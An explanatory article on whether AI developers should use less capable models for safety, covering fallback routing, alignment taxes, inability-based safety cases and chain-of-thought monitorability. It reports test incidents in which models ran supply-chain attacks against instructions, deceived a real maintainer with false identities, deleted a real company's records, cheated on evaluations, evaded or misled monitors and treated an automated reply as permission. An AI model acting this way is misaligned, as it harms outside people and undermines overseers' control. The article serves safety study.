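# Choosing a less capable AI model for safety: what it costs in inference and in capability

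## What does it mean to choose a less capable model for safety?

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the general public. When an automated filter flagged a user's biology question as risky, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice of the switch.

An AI developer usually has several models that could do a given job. Choosing a less capable model for safety means passing over the most capable one for another that the developer expects to lead to less harm. The harm might come from a person who misuses the model's answers, for instance to build a weapon or break into a computer network. It might also come from the model itself, if it cheats or deceives while it works and nobody catches it.

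A developer chooses a less capable model for safety only when it could have used a more capable one for the same job and decided against it to avoid harm. The definition includes the motive because many companies run small models simply because they are cheap and fast, and to an outsider the two choices can look the same.

### What makes one model more capable than another

Capability is how well a model performs tasks. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, or by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can finish.

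Much of a model's capability comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The scale of pretraining depends on how much text the model processes and how many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) it has. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) attributes a large portion of the intelligence of current systems to growth in both. A model with more parameters also needs more computation for every token (about a short word or part of one) that it reads or writes, so it costs more to run as well as to train.

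A freshly pretrained model has broad knowledge but follows instructions badly. Developers fix this in post-training by showing the model good answers to imitate and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming problems also teaches a model to work towards an answer in steps.

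The last ingredient matters only when someone uses the model. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how long they go on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has this setting, which customers turn up for better results and down for cheaper and faster ones. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it.

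One trained model therefore has a range of capability, and two models' ranges can overlap. OpenAI's researchers trained a family of models at different pretraining scales and found that a smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly.

### Size, age and capability

Smaller and older models are often weaker, but not always, and a developer that judged which model was safe by size or age would sometimes be wrong.

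The clearest counterexample on size is an early comparison reported in Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). It set GPT-3, a pretrained OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, against a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. Human raters on average preferred the small model's answers, even when the prompt to GPT-3 included worked examples. Preference is a loose measure of capability, since a rater may like a clear answer from a model that knows less. Still, the small model did what people wanted better than a model more than 130 times its size. Outsiders often can no longer compare models by size. For example, the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose Fable 5's parameter count.

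A model's age is also a poor guide to whether it is the less capable one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within two months of launching Fable 5, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5* announced that flagged biology questions to Fable 5 would now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The fallback model was then newer than the model it stood in for. Opus 5 qualified because it performed worse in biology research, which Anthropic says it tested with private and government partners.

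Opus 5 also shows that a model can be weaker than another at some tasks and stronger at others. By Anthropic's measurements, it beat Fable 5's best score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at just over a third of the cost. In cybersecurity, it came close to Mythos 5 (the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted) at finding software vulnerabilities but was far behind at turning them into working attacks. For safety, then, "less capable" has to mean less capable at the dangerous task, whatever the model's overall rank. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Opus 5 was standing in for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, on flagged biology requests, and the older Opus 4.8 on flagged cybersecurity requests.

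### The forms of the choice

A developer who wants better oversight can run a smaller, less capable model and let it reason for longer, which gives an observer a longer written chain of thought to inspect. The smaller model does all of the work, and the developer tries to recover most of the lost performance with the extra computation. OpenAI calls the added inference compute and the loss of some capability a "monitorability tax".

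With fallback, the best model handles ordinary requests, and a classifier, a small model that sorts requests or answers into safe and risky, sends the risky ones to a weaker model. Fallback guards mainly against misuse by people, and it depends on the classifier, because a dangerous request that the classifier misses still reaches the best model. A developer could instead refuse flagged requests outright, but Anthropic argues that an answer from a good second model serves an innocent user far better than a refusal.

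A developer can also release its second-best model and hold back the best. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, while the general public kept using weaker models. Because this approach doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, it needs no classifier, but it also keeps the best model from people with harmless requests.

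The later restrictions on Mythos differ from choosing a less capable model for safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A customer without access to Mythos 5.2 still gets the strong model for most work, and gets a weaker one only when a safeguard blocks a request.

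The remaining form concerns the company's own research. Developers use AI models to write code, run experiments and study other models. A cautious developer could keep using an older model for that work while it tests the newest one, and customers may never notice. A poorly understood model might do harm with access to the company's computers and code, and an older model at least has a longer record of use.

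All of these leave the strong model as it is and give some of its work to another, whereas data filtering and unlearning change the model itself. Data filtering removes material such as weapons research from the training text so that the model never learns it, while unlearning is an attempt to erase such knowledge after training. A report on safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes weaknesses in both. Heavy filtering damages useful work because the same biology text can support both vaccine design and weapon design, and a model may still piece the missing knowledge together from harmless sources. Further training on a small dataset can restore what unlearning removed. Anthropic had a related difficulty with Opus 5, which improved substantially at cybersecurity tasks as its general ability grew, even though Anthropic had deliberately not trained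 it on them.

A developer can also weaken a strong model's answers at the time of use. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that did this for requests about building frontier AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the model still replied, but with hidden limits on its effectiveness, and that critics objected because users could not know they were getting a worse answer. Anthropic then replaced the hidden limits with a fallback to an Opus model, according to the change log in its system card, the report on a model's tests, abilities and risks that a developer publishes with it. Both designs give users less than the best model could do, but users can decide whether to look elsewhere only if they are told about the switch.

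### The safety tax

A safety tax, more commonly called an alignment tax, is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system compared with the best system built without regard to safety. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act as people intend. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with separating two responses to the tax: getting developers to accept it, through persuasion or coordination among them, and making it smaller.

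Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote his post, divides the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a drop in what the system can do. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the safer model scores less, the difference is the tax. Leike prefers to convert the difference into computation. Let C be the inference compute that the original model needs to reach Z, and C′ the compute that the safer model needs to reach the same score. The tax is then

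T = (C′ − C) / C.

If the safer model matches the original only when it answers every question twice and the developer keeps the better answer, compute doubles and T is 100%. In Leike's other example, a model needs the best of four attempts on one task in ten, and he puts the tax at 40%. That figure is right if the four attempts follow a failed first one, but if the first attempt counts among the four, the extra compute is 30%.

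Sometimes no amount of extra reasoning gets the weaker model to Z, so T has no finite value. This limit is a problem for a developer that wants a cheap way to oversee its model, but fallback depends on it. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests passed to it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If it could make up the gap by thinking for longer, sending it a request about a dangerous virus would not protect anyone.

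A development tax is the effort and money spent on making a system safer, such as researchers' time, computation and payments to human raters. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. He adds that most of this cost does not depend on the model's size, so the tax is a smaller percentage of the development cost for a more expensive model.

A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is safe enough to use. OpenAI took about nine months to get there with GPT-3. By late 2022, Leike thought it would take about three months to produce a pretty good model by reusing data and code, though he expected the methods to stop working on more capable systems.

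Leike did not write about choosing weaker models, but his categories fit the four forms fairly well:

| Form of the choice | Performance | Development | Time to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, longer reasoning | Extra inference compute and a small loss of capability, on all work | Low if the smaller model already exists | Little or none |
| Fallback for flagged requests | Large loss on flagged requests, almost none on the rest | Building and retraining classifiers | Shorter delay than holding the model back |
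| Releasing the second-best model | Loss on every request where the best model would do better | Work on safeguards during the wait | The main cost |
| Older models for internal research | Slower or more expensive research | Low | Possible delay to later models |

A developer can accept weaker performance in one area to avoid delaying a model's release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that biologists would get weaker answers to many harmless questions. Anthropic estimated that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

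Leike argues that a much higher performance tax is acceptable for internal research than for a product. If using AI systems for alignment research would cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%. He thinks that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable in some cases, provided that it does not compound from one generation of models to the next. This argument depends on the fact that alignment research does not compete for customers. It applies poorly to research on the company's next product, where a slower model would delay the launch.

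### What a developer has to estimate

Risk avoided is the expected harm from using the best model minus the expected harm from using the weaker one. It is the hardest quantity to estimate because the worst harms are rare and nobody can observe both outcomes. Developers instead compare models on tests of dangerous abilities, such as how well Opus 5 and Mythos 5 write software attacks. A gap in ability is evidence about risk, but it does not give the probability that someone would have carried out an attack.

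The added inference compute is easier to measure, and it can be negative. A smaller model that reasons at length may use far more tokens than the model it replaces. But a fallback model may also be cheaper, as Opus 5 was at launch, when it cost half as much per token as Fable 5. Price is only a rough guide to compute, but there is no evidence that this kind of fallback uses more compute.

How much capability is lost depends on the user's work. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, with its fallback switched on, scored four points above Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models across many benchmarks. That gap is a fair measure of what an average user would lose if Anthropic had released only Opus 4.8, but a poor one for a virologist. More than 95% of sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no fallback, but in August 2026 the company conceded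 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

Ground lost to rivals means the customers, revenue and research progress that go to developers who did not take the same precaution. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch between models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. His account gives Leike's view some anecdotal support, but it covers only his own customers and does not show how many left.

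This loss also affects how much risk the choice avoids. If a user with bad intentions gets a weaker answer from one company but a full answer from its competitor, the first company has reduced its own part in the harm but may not have reduced the harm itself.

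## Why would a weaker model be safer, and when is it not?

A weaker model gives less help to someone who wants to misuse it, and it can do less damage if it misbehaves. The evidence is mixed on whether it also behaves better.

### Models that cannot do the harm

The simplest argument for a weaker model is that it can't do the dangerous thing at all. This is an inability argument, one of four kinds that Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) describes for use in safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Developers can argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that it could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring (control), that it will behave well even though it could do great harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe (deference).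 As systems become more powerful, developers have to move from inability towards the other three.

The safety argument that a model is unable to cause harm relies on the fewest assumptions. A developer who has shown that a model cannot help to design a dangerous virus does not also have to show that the model would refuse, that a filter would catch the request or that the user is honest. The evidence is also easier to get, because a capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, while an alignment test has to establish whether the model will misbehave when it has the chance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the latter a significantly harder scientific problem.

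To make an inability argument, a developer names a harm, works out what a model would have to do to cause it, and picks test tasks no harder than those steps. If the model fails the tasks even with good tools and plenty of computation, it should also be unable to cause the harm. In November 2024, AISI published a template for making this argument about offensive cyber capabilities. But the condition about tools and computation is hard to meet. AISI later found that raising the cap on computation in tests of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) changed how capable the models appeared to be. A model may therefore score low only because the tester stopped too early.

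A test from late 2026 shows how sharply models can differ. AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the Astra models' successes at 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 completed runs. A developer that used Sol instead of Astra would have had at least the beginnings of an inability argument against this kind of attack.

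Sol's failure is only partial evidence that it is safe. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. These conditions make the Astra results a poor guide to attacks on real companies, but they also made the task easier for Sol, which makes its failure slightly stronger evidence. But AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so an expert working with Sol might succeed where Sol alone did not.

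Sol had some success on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models' offensive security skills, reports results from a test of attacks on real software and hardware. On the easy challenges, Astra succeeded 63% of the time and Sol 14%. Sol's rate is much lower, but Sol can carry out some attacks, so a developer would still need safeguards on it.

Inability arguments also go out of date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them but later ones could not, because the best systems would eventually cross the thresholds for dangerous capability. It also noted that developers had no well-established methods for supporting the other arguments. A developer in that position can go back to a model for which the inability argument still holds. This gives the developer some time, but people keep finding better ways to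 use old models, and the argument has to account for those too.

### How weak is weak enough?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "stunting" for deliberately limiting an AI system's intellectual abilities or its access to information, for instance by running it on slow hardware with little memory. He warned that a system stunted too little might still be clever enough to improve itself and escape its makers' control, while one stunted too much would be just another ordinary program, so building it would gain nothing.

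Bostrom had in mind a builder who must guess what level of capability is safe in a system unlike any before it. A developer choosing among finished models has an easier job because it can test each one first. But the dilemma remains wherever useful and harmful work need the same skill. A model can summarise a biology textbook without being able to design a virus, whereas in vaccine research, a model too weak to help an attacker may also be too weak to help a scientist. Cybersecurity seems to fall between these two cases. Claude Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 much further in exploiting software flaws than in finding them, so it could give defenders much of the benefit with less risk.

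In *Minimality principle*, a wiki entry he last edited in 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work that people do, should carry out the least dangerous plan that would prevent later AGIs from destroying the world. He assumed that other AGIs would soon follow the first and might do this. He also assumed that the first AGI's builders would be in an extremely dangerous position, in which any extra power in the system meant extra danger.

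Yudkowsky judged the danger of a plan by the thinking it requires from the AI, not by how risky its physical actions look. By that standard, a hypothetical plan to build alarming-looking machinery could be safer than a peaceful-looking campaign to persuade governments. The machinery might need only narrow engineering, while the campaign would need a system that is very good at modelling and influencing people.

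Applied to today's models, the principle would mean using the least capable model that can do the job. This is less demanding than "use the weakest model", because a model that fails at the job doesn't satisfy it. Yudkowsky himself did not think a weak system would be enough for the task he had in mind.

A model that is too weak for its task may even be less safe. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a cybersecurity test that went wrong in July 2026, says there is good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. A task that is routine for a strong model can be near-impossible for a weaker one. However, AISI observed strong models on a partly misconfigured test, so its finding only suggests how weak models might behave when a task is too hard for them.

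### Tests in which the stronger model did worse

The best evidence that stronger models can behave more dangerously comes from AISI, which did not build the models it compared. In September 2026 it published results from a simulated security test in which OpenAI's models could attack software outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity.

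Completing an attack takes both willingness and skill, and the 29.2% figure does not separate them. The figures would look much the same if Sol had tried as often as Astra but been about a fifth as likely to succeed. AISI also reported that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the two older models, which suggests that the models differed in more than skill. The combined figure is still the relevant one for a developer choosing a model, because an attack that fails for lack of skill usually does less harm.

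Astra often asked for permission before attacking, whereas the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have prevented some of these attacks by saying no. But Astra also completed some attacks after AISI had rewritten the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

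The main limitation, according to AISI, is that a model may behave differently when it notices that its environment is simulated. AISI already had evidence from the real internet, which it had collected by accident. In July 2026, it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and disabling the developers' cyber classifiers. After its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, AISI found that in 10 runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public project and used false identities to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

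| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the runs with unauthorised action and for the five other models were calculated by subtraction from AISI's totals. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. This difference is weaker evidence for using a less capable model than it appears, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. The 44 clean runs also don't show that each of the other models was safe. They average about nine runs per model, and a model that took unauthorised action in 21% of runs would still have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without doing so.

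AISI and Anthropic went back to the incident in October, restarting Mythos 5 partway through the original record to see what it would do next. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's replays from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. AISI repeatedly changed the information given to Mythos 5 to make clear that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

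The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that AISI found "motivated reasoning" more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. AISI used the term for reasoning biased towards whatever conclusion let the model carry on with its task, which here tended to be the false conclusion that its targets were simulated. A more capable model can presumably argue more convincingly for a bad conclusion. In a separate incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was not real.

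### Newer models that behave better

A newer model can be safer than an older one, so Mythos 5's behaviour doesn't show that misbehaviour grows with capability. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company recreated elements of the incidents in simulation and tested several models. In one simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. A developer that went back to Mythos 5 because it distrusted the newest model would have chosen one that did worse on this test.

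Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. It found that such reasoning had generally declined across its released models over time, and that more alignment training reduced it further, so Mythos 5 looked like an outlier in a trend towards better behaviour. An internal research model of roughly the same capability, also covered in the assessment, behaved somewhat differently. It stopped its attack when it finally identified the systems as real, although it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

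AISI's study of cheating points in the same direction. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. All the models it tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, without any prompting to do so. The Decoder lists the share of runs in which each model made an attempt:

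| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.7, cheated slightly less often. AISI saw no clear trend between capability and cheating, and thought that the details of training, including alignment training, had a substantial influence. An AI monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so these are minimum rates. If it missed more of the cheating by stronger models, which may be better at hiding it, the true ranking could be different.

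Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their newest models as better aligned than earlier ones. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, was the best-performing model on alignment that it had tested, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket objected that the launch announcement left out independent findings that weaken OpenAI's claims.

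AISI's simulation ranked the same two models the other way round. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI measured how often a model went beyond an authorised target at all, while AISI counted completed attacks of one kind. Astra may have learned to respect a boundary in the situations OpenAI trained and tested it on, but still cross it in others. If so, a developer can't use either percentage to predict how often the model would misbehave in the developer's own work, and would have to test both models on something close to that work.

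There are reasons to discount the developers' claims somewhat. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5.5 often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also conceded in its September assessment that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly reports that an earlier model's most concerning behaviour appeared only after Anthropic's staff had started to use it internally, under monitoring. An older model has already been through this period of discovery, so its known faults may look worse than a new model's unknown ones only because people have had time to find them.

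A small, less capable model can sometimes behave better in tests than larger models of the same period, in which case developers do not have to choose between lower capability and better behaviour. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour in automated tests than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Haiku was also the newest of the three, so it may have benefited from later training methods.

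### How the best-behaved model can carry the greatest risk

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin, but also wrote that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

The system card reconciled the claims by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in more danger, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more remote and dangerous places.

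The strong model is riskier in this comparison for two reasons. First, people trust it with harder work, more access and less supervision. A developer can avoid this by giving it only the work and permissions that the weak model would have had. Second, the strong model can do more damage from the same starting point, as the Zero Energy test suggests. A developer can't remove this difference by changing the job, so it is the better argument for using a weaker model.

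AISI similarly argued that even if the rate of cheating stays constant as models improve, the consequences could grow, because stronger models may find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging when they succeed. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its monitors when testers instructed them to. The case for preferring smaller models depends partly on whether their reasoning is easier to read.

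### The faults of weaker models

A weaker model may understand less about its situation and do harm by mistake. In one incident in Anthropic's assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company in what should have been a closed environment. It found a real company with a similar name, recognised that the company was real, and assumed that it was a permitted target. The model attacked it in four runs, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic called this reckless because Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption.

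Opus 4.7's error was easier to correct than Mythos 5's behaviour. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. In its own incident, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Clearer instructions, which are easy to give, therefore reduced the weaker model's error in this case. But Opus 4.7 still deleted a company's records, and an early version of the even older Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

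Older models may also be easier to manipulate. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 UK government release, says that the time testers at the AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an improvement of about 40 times. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

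That comparison offers some evidence about a model's age but little about its size. Developers were improving their safeguards at the same time as their models, and the gain may have come more from the safeguards. A small new model could have the same protection as a large one, and developers could put new filters around an old model. But a developer that brings back an old model with its old safeguards may give attackers an easier target.

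The harm from a weaker model's poorer protection depends on what the model can do once jailbroken. If it cannot help with a dangerous virus, a successful jailbreak gets the attacker a useless answer. If it can help partway, choosing it over a stronger, better-protected model may raise or lower the risk. Sol's record on Irregular's easy attacks shows that it can help partway with cyberattacks.

### A worked example of expected harm

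A simple calculation can combine these considerations. Let p be the probability that a model misbehaves on a task and d the average damage when it does. The expected harm per task is then p × d. The weaker model is safer on this measure if

p(weaker) × d(weaker) < p(stronger) × d(stronger).

The numbers and units of damage in this example are invented. Suppose the stronger model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks and does 1,000 units of damage each time. Its expected harm is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.10 units per task. The weaker model misbehaves five times as often, once in 2,000 tasks, but does only 100 units of damage each time because it is less skilled. Its expected harm is 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05 units per task, half that of the stronger model, so it is the safer choice here.

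If both models instead work in a closed environment where either could do at most 100 units of damage, the stronger model's expected harm falls to 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, while the weaker model's stays at 0.05. Containment has removed the weaker model's advantage of being able to do less damage, but the weaker model is still more likely to misbehave. A developer that can rely on its containment should therefore prefer the stronger model, although the July incidents show how easily someone can leave an internet connection open.

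Ordinary mistakes can also change which model is safer. In the open environment from earlier, suppose the weaker model makes an honest error that causes 10 units of harm in one task out of 100, and the stronger model does so in one out of 500. This adds 0.10 to the weaker model's expected harm and 0.02 to the stronger one's. The totals are then 0.15 and 0.12, so the weaker model has the higher expected harm, mostly because of small, frequent errors unrelated to deception or attack.

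Nobody knows the exact probability p that a model will misbehave on a task, least of all for a new model. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its tests missed something and that the stronger model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks rather than once in 10,000. The average probability becomes 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019. Expected harm from misbehaviour rises from 0.10 to 0.19, and the total with honest errors is 0.21. If the developer has no such doubt about the weaker model, because it has used that model for longer, the weaker model again has the lower expected harm.

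| Invented case | Weaker model | Stronger model | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour only | 0.05 | 0.10 | Weaker |
| Damage capped at 100 units | 0.05 | 0.01 | Stronger |
| Misbehaviour and honest errors, no cap | 0.15 | 0.12 | Stronger |
| The same, with doubt about the stronger model's tests | 0.15 | 0.21 | Weaker |

Comparing models by their average harm can obscure a small chance of something irreversible. A developer might accept more ordinary errors from a weak model to avoid a very rare catastrophe from a strong one, even if the weak model's expected harm is slightly higher. This makes the inability argument attractive, because if the weaker model cannot cause the catastrophe at all, the developer doesn't need to know how often it would attempt to.

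Real data rarely cover every term in the formula. AISI's cheating study found rates of 9.1% for Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.7 cheated about 1.17 times as often. If the same ratio held in real work, Opus 4.7 would be safer whenever the average cheat by Mythos Preview did over 17% more damage than the average cheat by Opus 4.7. That seems quite likely for a model with much stronger cyber skills, but the study counted attempts and did not measure the damage each would have done.

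## Is a smaller model that reasons longer easier to oversee?

OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model was easier to oversee than a larger one if it reasoned for long enough to match the larger one's performance. A smaller model has to write down more of its reasoning to reach the same answer, which gives an observer more to read. But the finding is based on a single family of models, and OpenAI has since released a model that can do much more than its predecessors without writing down any reasoning.

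### Why a smaller model writes more down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes results, called activations, and passes them to the layer above. Activations are long lists of numbers that researchers cannot yet read reliably. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that a late layer's results can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it.

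The number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning a model can take in a row before it writes something. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps, each building on the last. A large model that can take ten steps per token has to write at least four tokens, while a small model limited to four steps per token has to write at least ten. Real models don't divide their work so neatly, but the small model writes out more of its intermediate results.

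A larger model usually has more layers and does more calculation in each. OpenAI expected larger models to be harder to monitor at a fixed level of capability because a model that does more computation per token can do more of its thinking in the activations.

How far an observer can rely on a model's written reasoning depends on the task. Some tasks are so hard that a model must write down at least part of its reasoning to do them. On easier tasks a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, but Korbak and colleagues warn that future models might lose or override that tendency. The argument for a smaller model is that it has to write out its reasoning on some tasks that a larger model could do without writing any.

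The written reasoning also has to be understandable and fairly candid. Models learn from human text, so they mostly use words in their ordinary senses. OpenAI tries to reward its reasoning models only for their results, because a model punished for writing that it plans to cheat might learn to cheat without writing it.

Some harmful acts need almost no reasoning. For example, a small model could delete a customer's records without writing down why. It is an open question whether the most serious harmful acts need more reasoning.

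### How OpenAI scores monitorability

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, an OpenAI post by Guan, Wang and colleagues (April 2026), defines monitorability as whether a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict a property of interest about a model's behaviour from that model's reasoning. Monitoring can fail because the reasoning leaves out relevant information or because the monitor can't understand the information that is there. The reasoning doesn't have to include every step, though. A model doing long multiplication can leave out 2 × 2 = 4, because the monitor already knows it.

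OpenAI's test suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can tell which solution the model used. The rest concern something researchers can check in the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

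The score, g-mean², combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate) with the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears (the true negative rate). The name refers to the squared geometric mean of the two, which is their product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor's score is the share of cheating it catches multiplied by the share of honest work it clears. A hypothetical monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. Tests that use hints need a modified score, since the model would sometimes have given the same answer without the hint.

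Those tests are also sensitive to chance. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and a hint with no real effect will still seem to have a positive effect about half the time. The December 2025 study kept all such cases. Guan and colleagues later introduced a stricter rule, which uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. Under that rule, an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be noise. OpenAI's comparison of model sizes used the older rule, so some of the differences it found may also be noise.

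### The comparison at equal capability

OpenAI trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much pretraining compute for the largest as for the smallest. The larger models had more and wider layers. OpenAI then trained every model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort and recorded its average pass rate on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and programming contest problems (CodeForces). They interpolated between the measured effort levels to compare the monitorability of different models at the same pass rate.

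In general, a smaller model run at higher reasoning effort could reach capability comparable to that of a large model run at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more total inference compute because it wrote many more tokens.

OpenAI found that longer reasoning generally makes models of any size more monitorable, so a developer could let the large model reason for longer instead of switching to a smaller one. When OpenAI compared these two uses of extra computation, the large model was somewhat more capable, but the smaller model was much more monitorable. This suggests that the length of reasoning alone does not explain the smaller model's advantage.

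The two parts of the monitorability tax come from two comparisons. Compared with the large model at low effort, the smaller model has about the same capability but uses more inference compute. Compared with the large model given that same added compute, the smaller model is slightly less capable. A developer would not incur both parts in full, because they are measured from different starting points.

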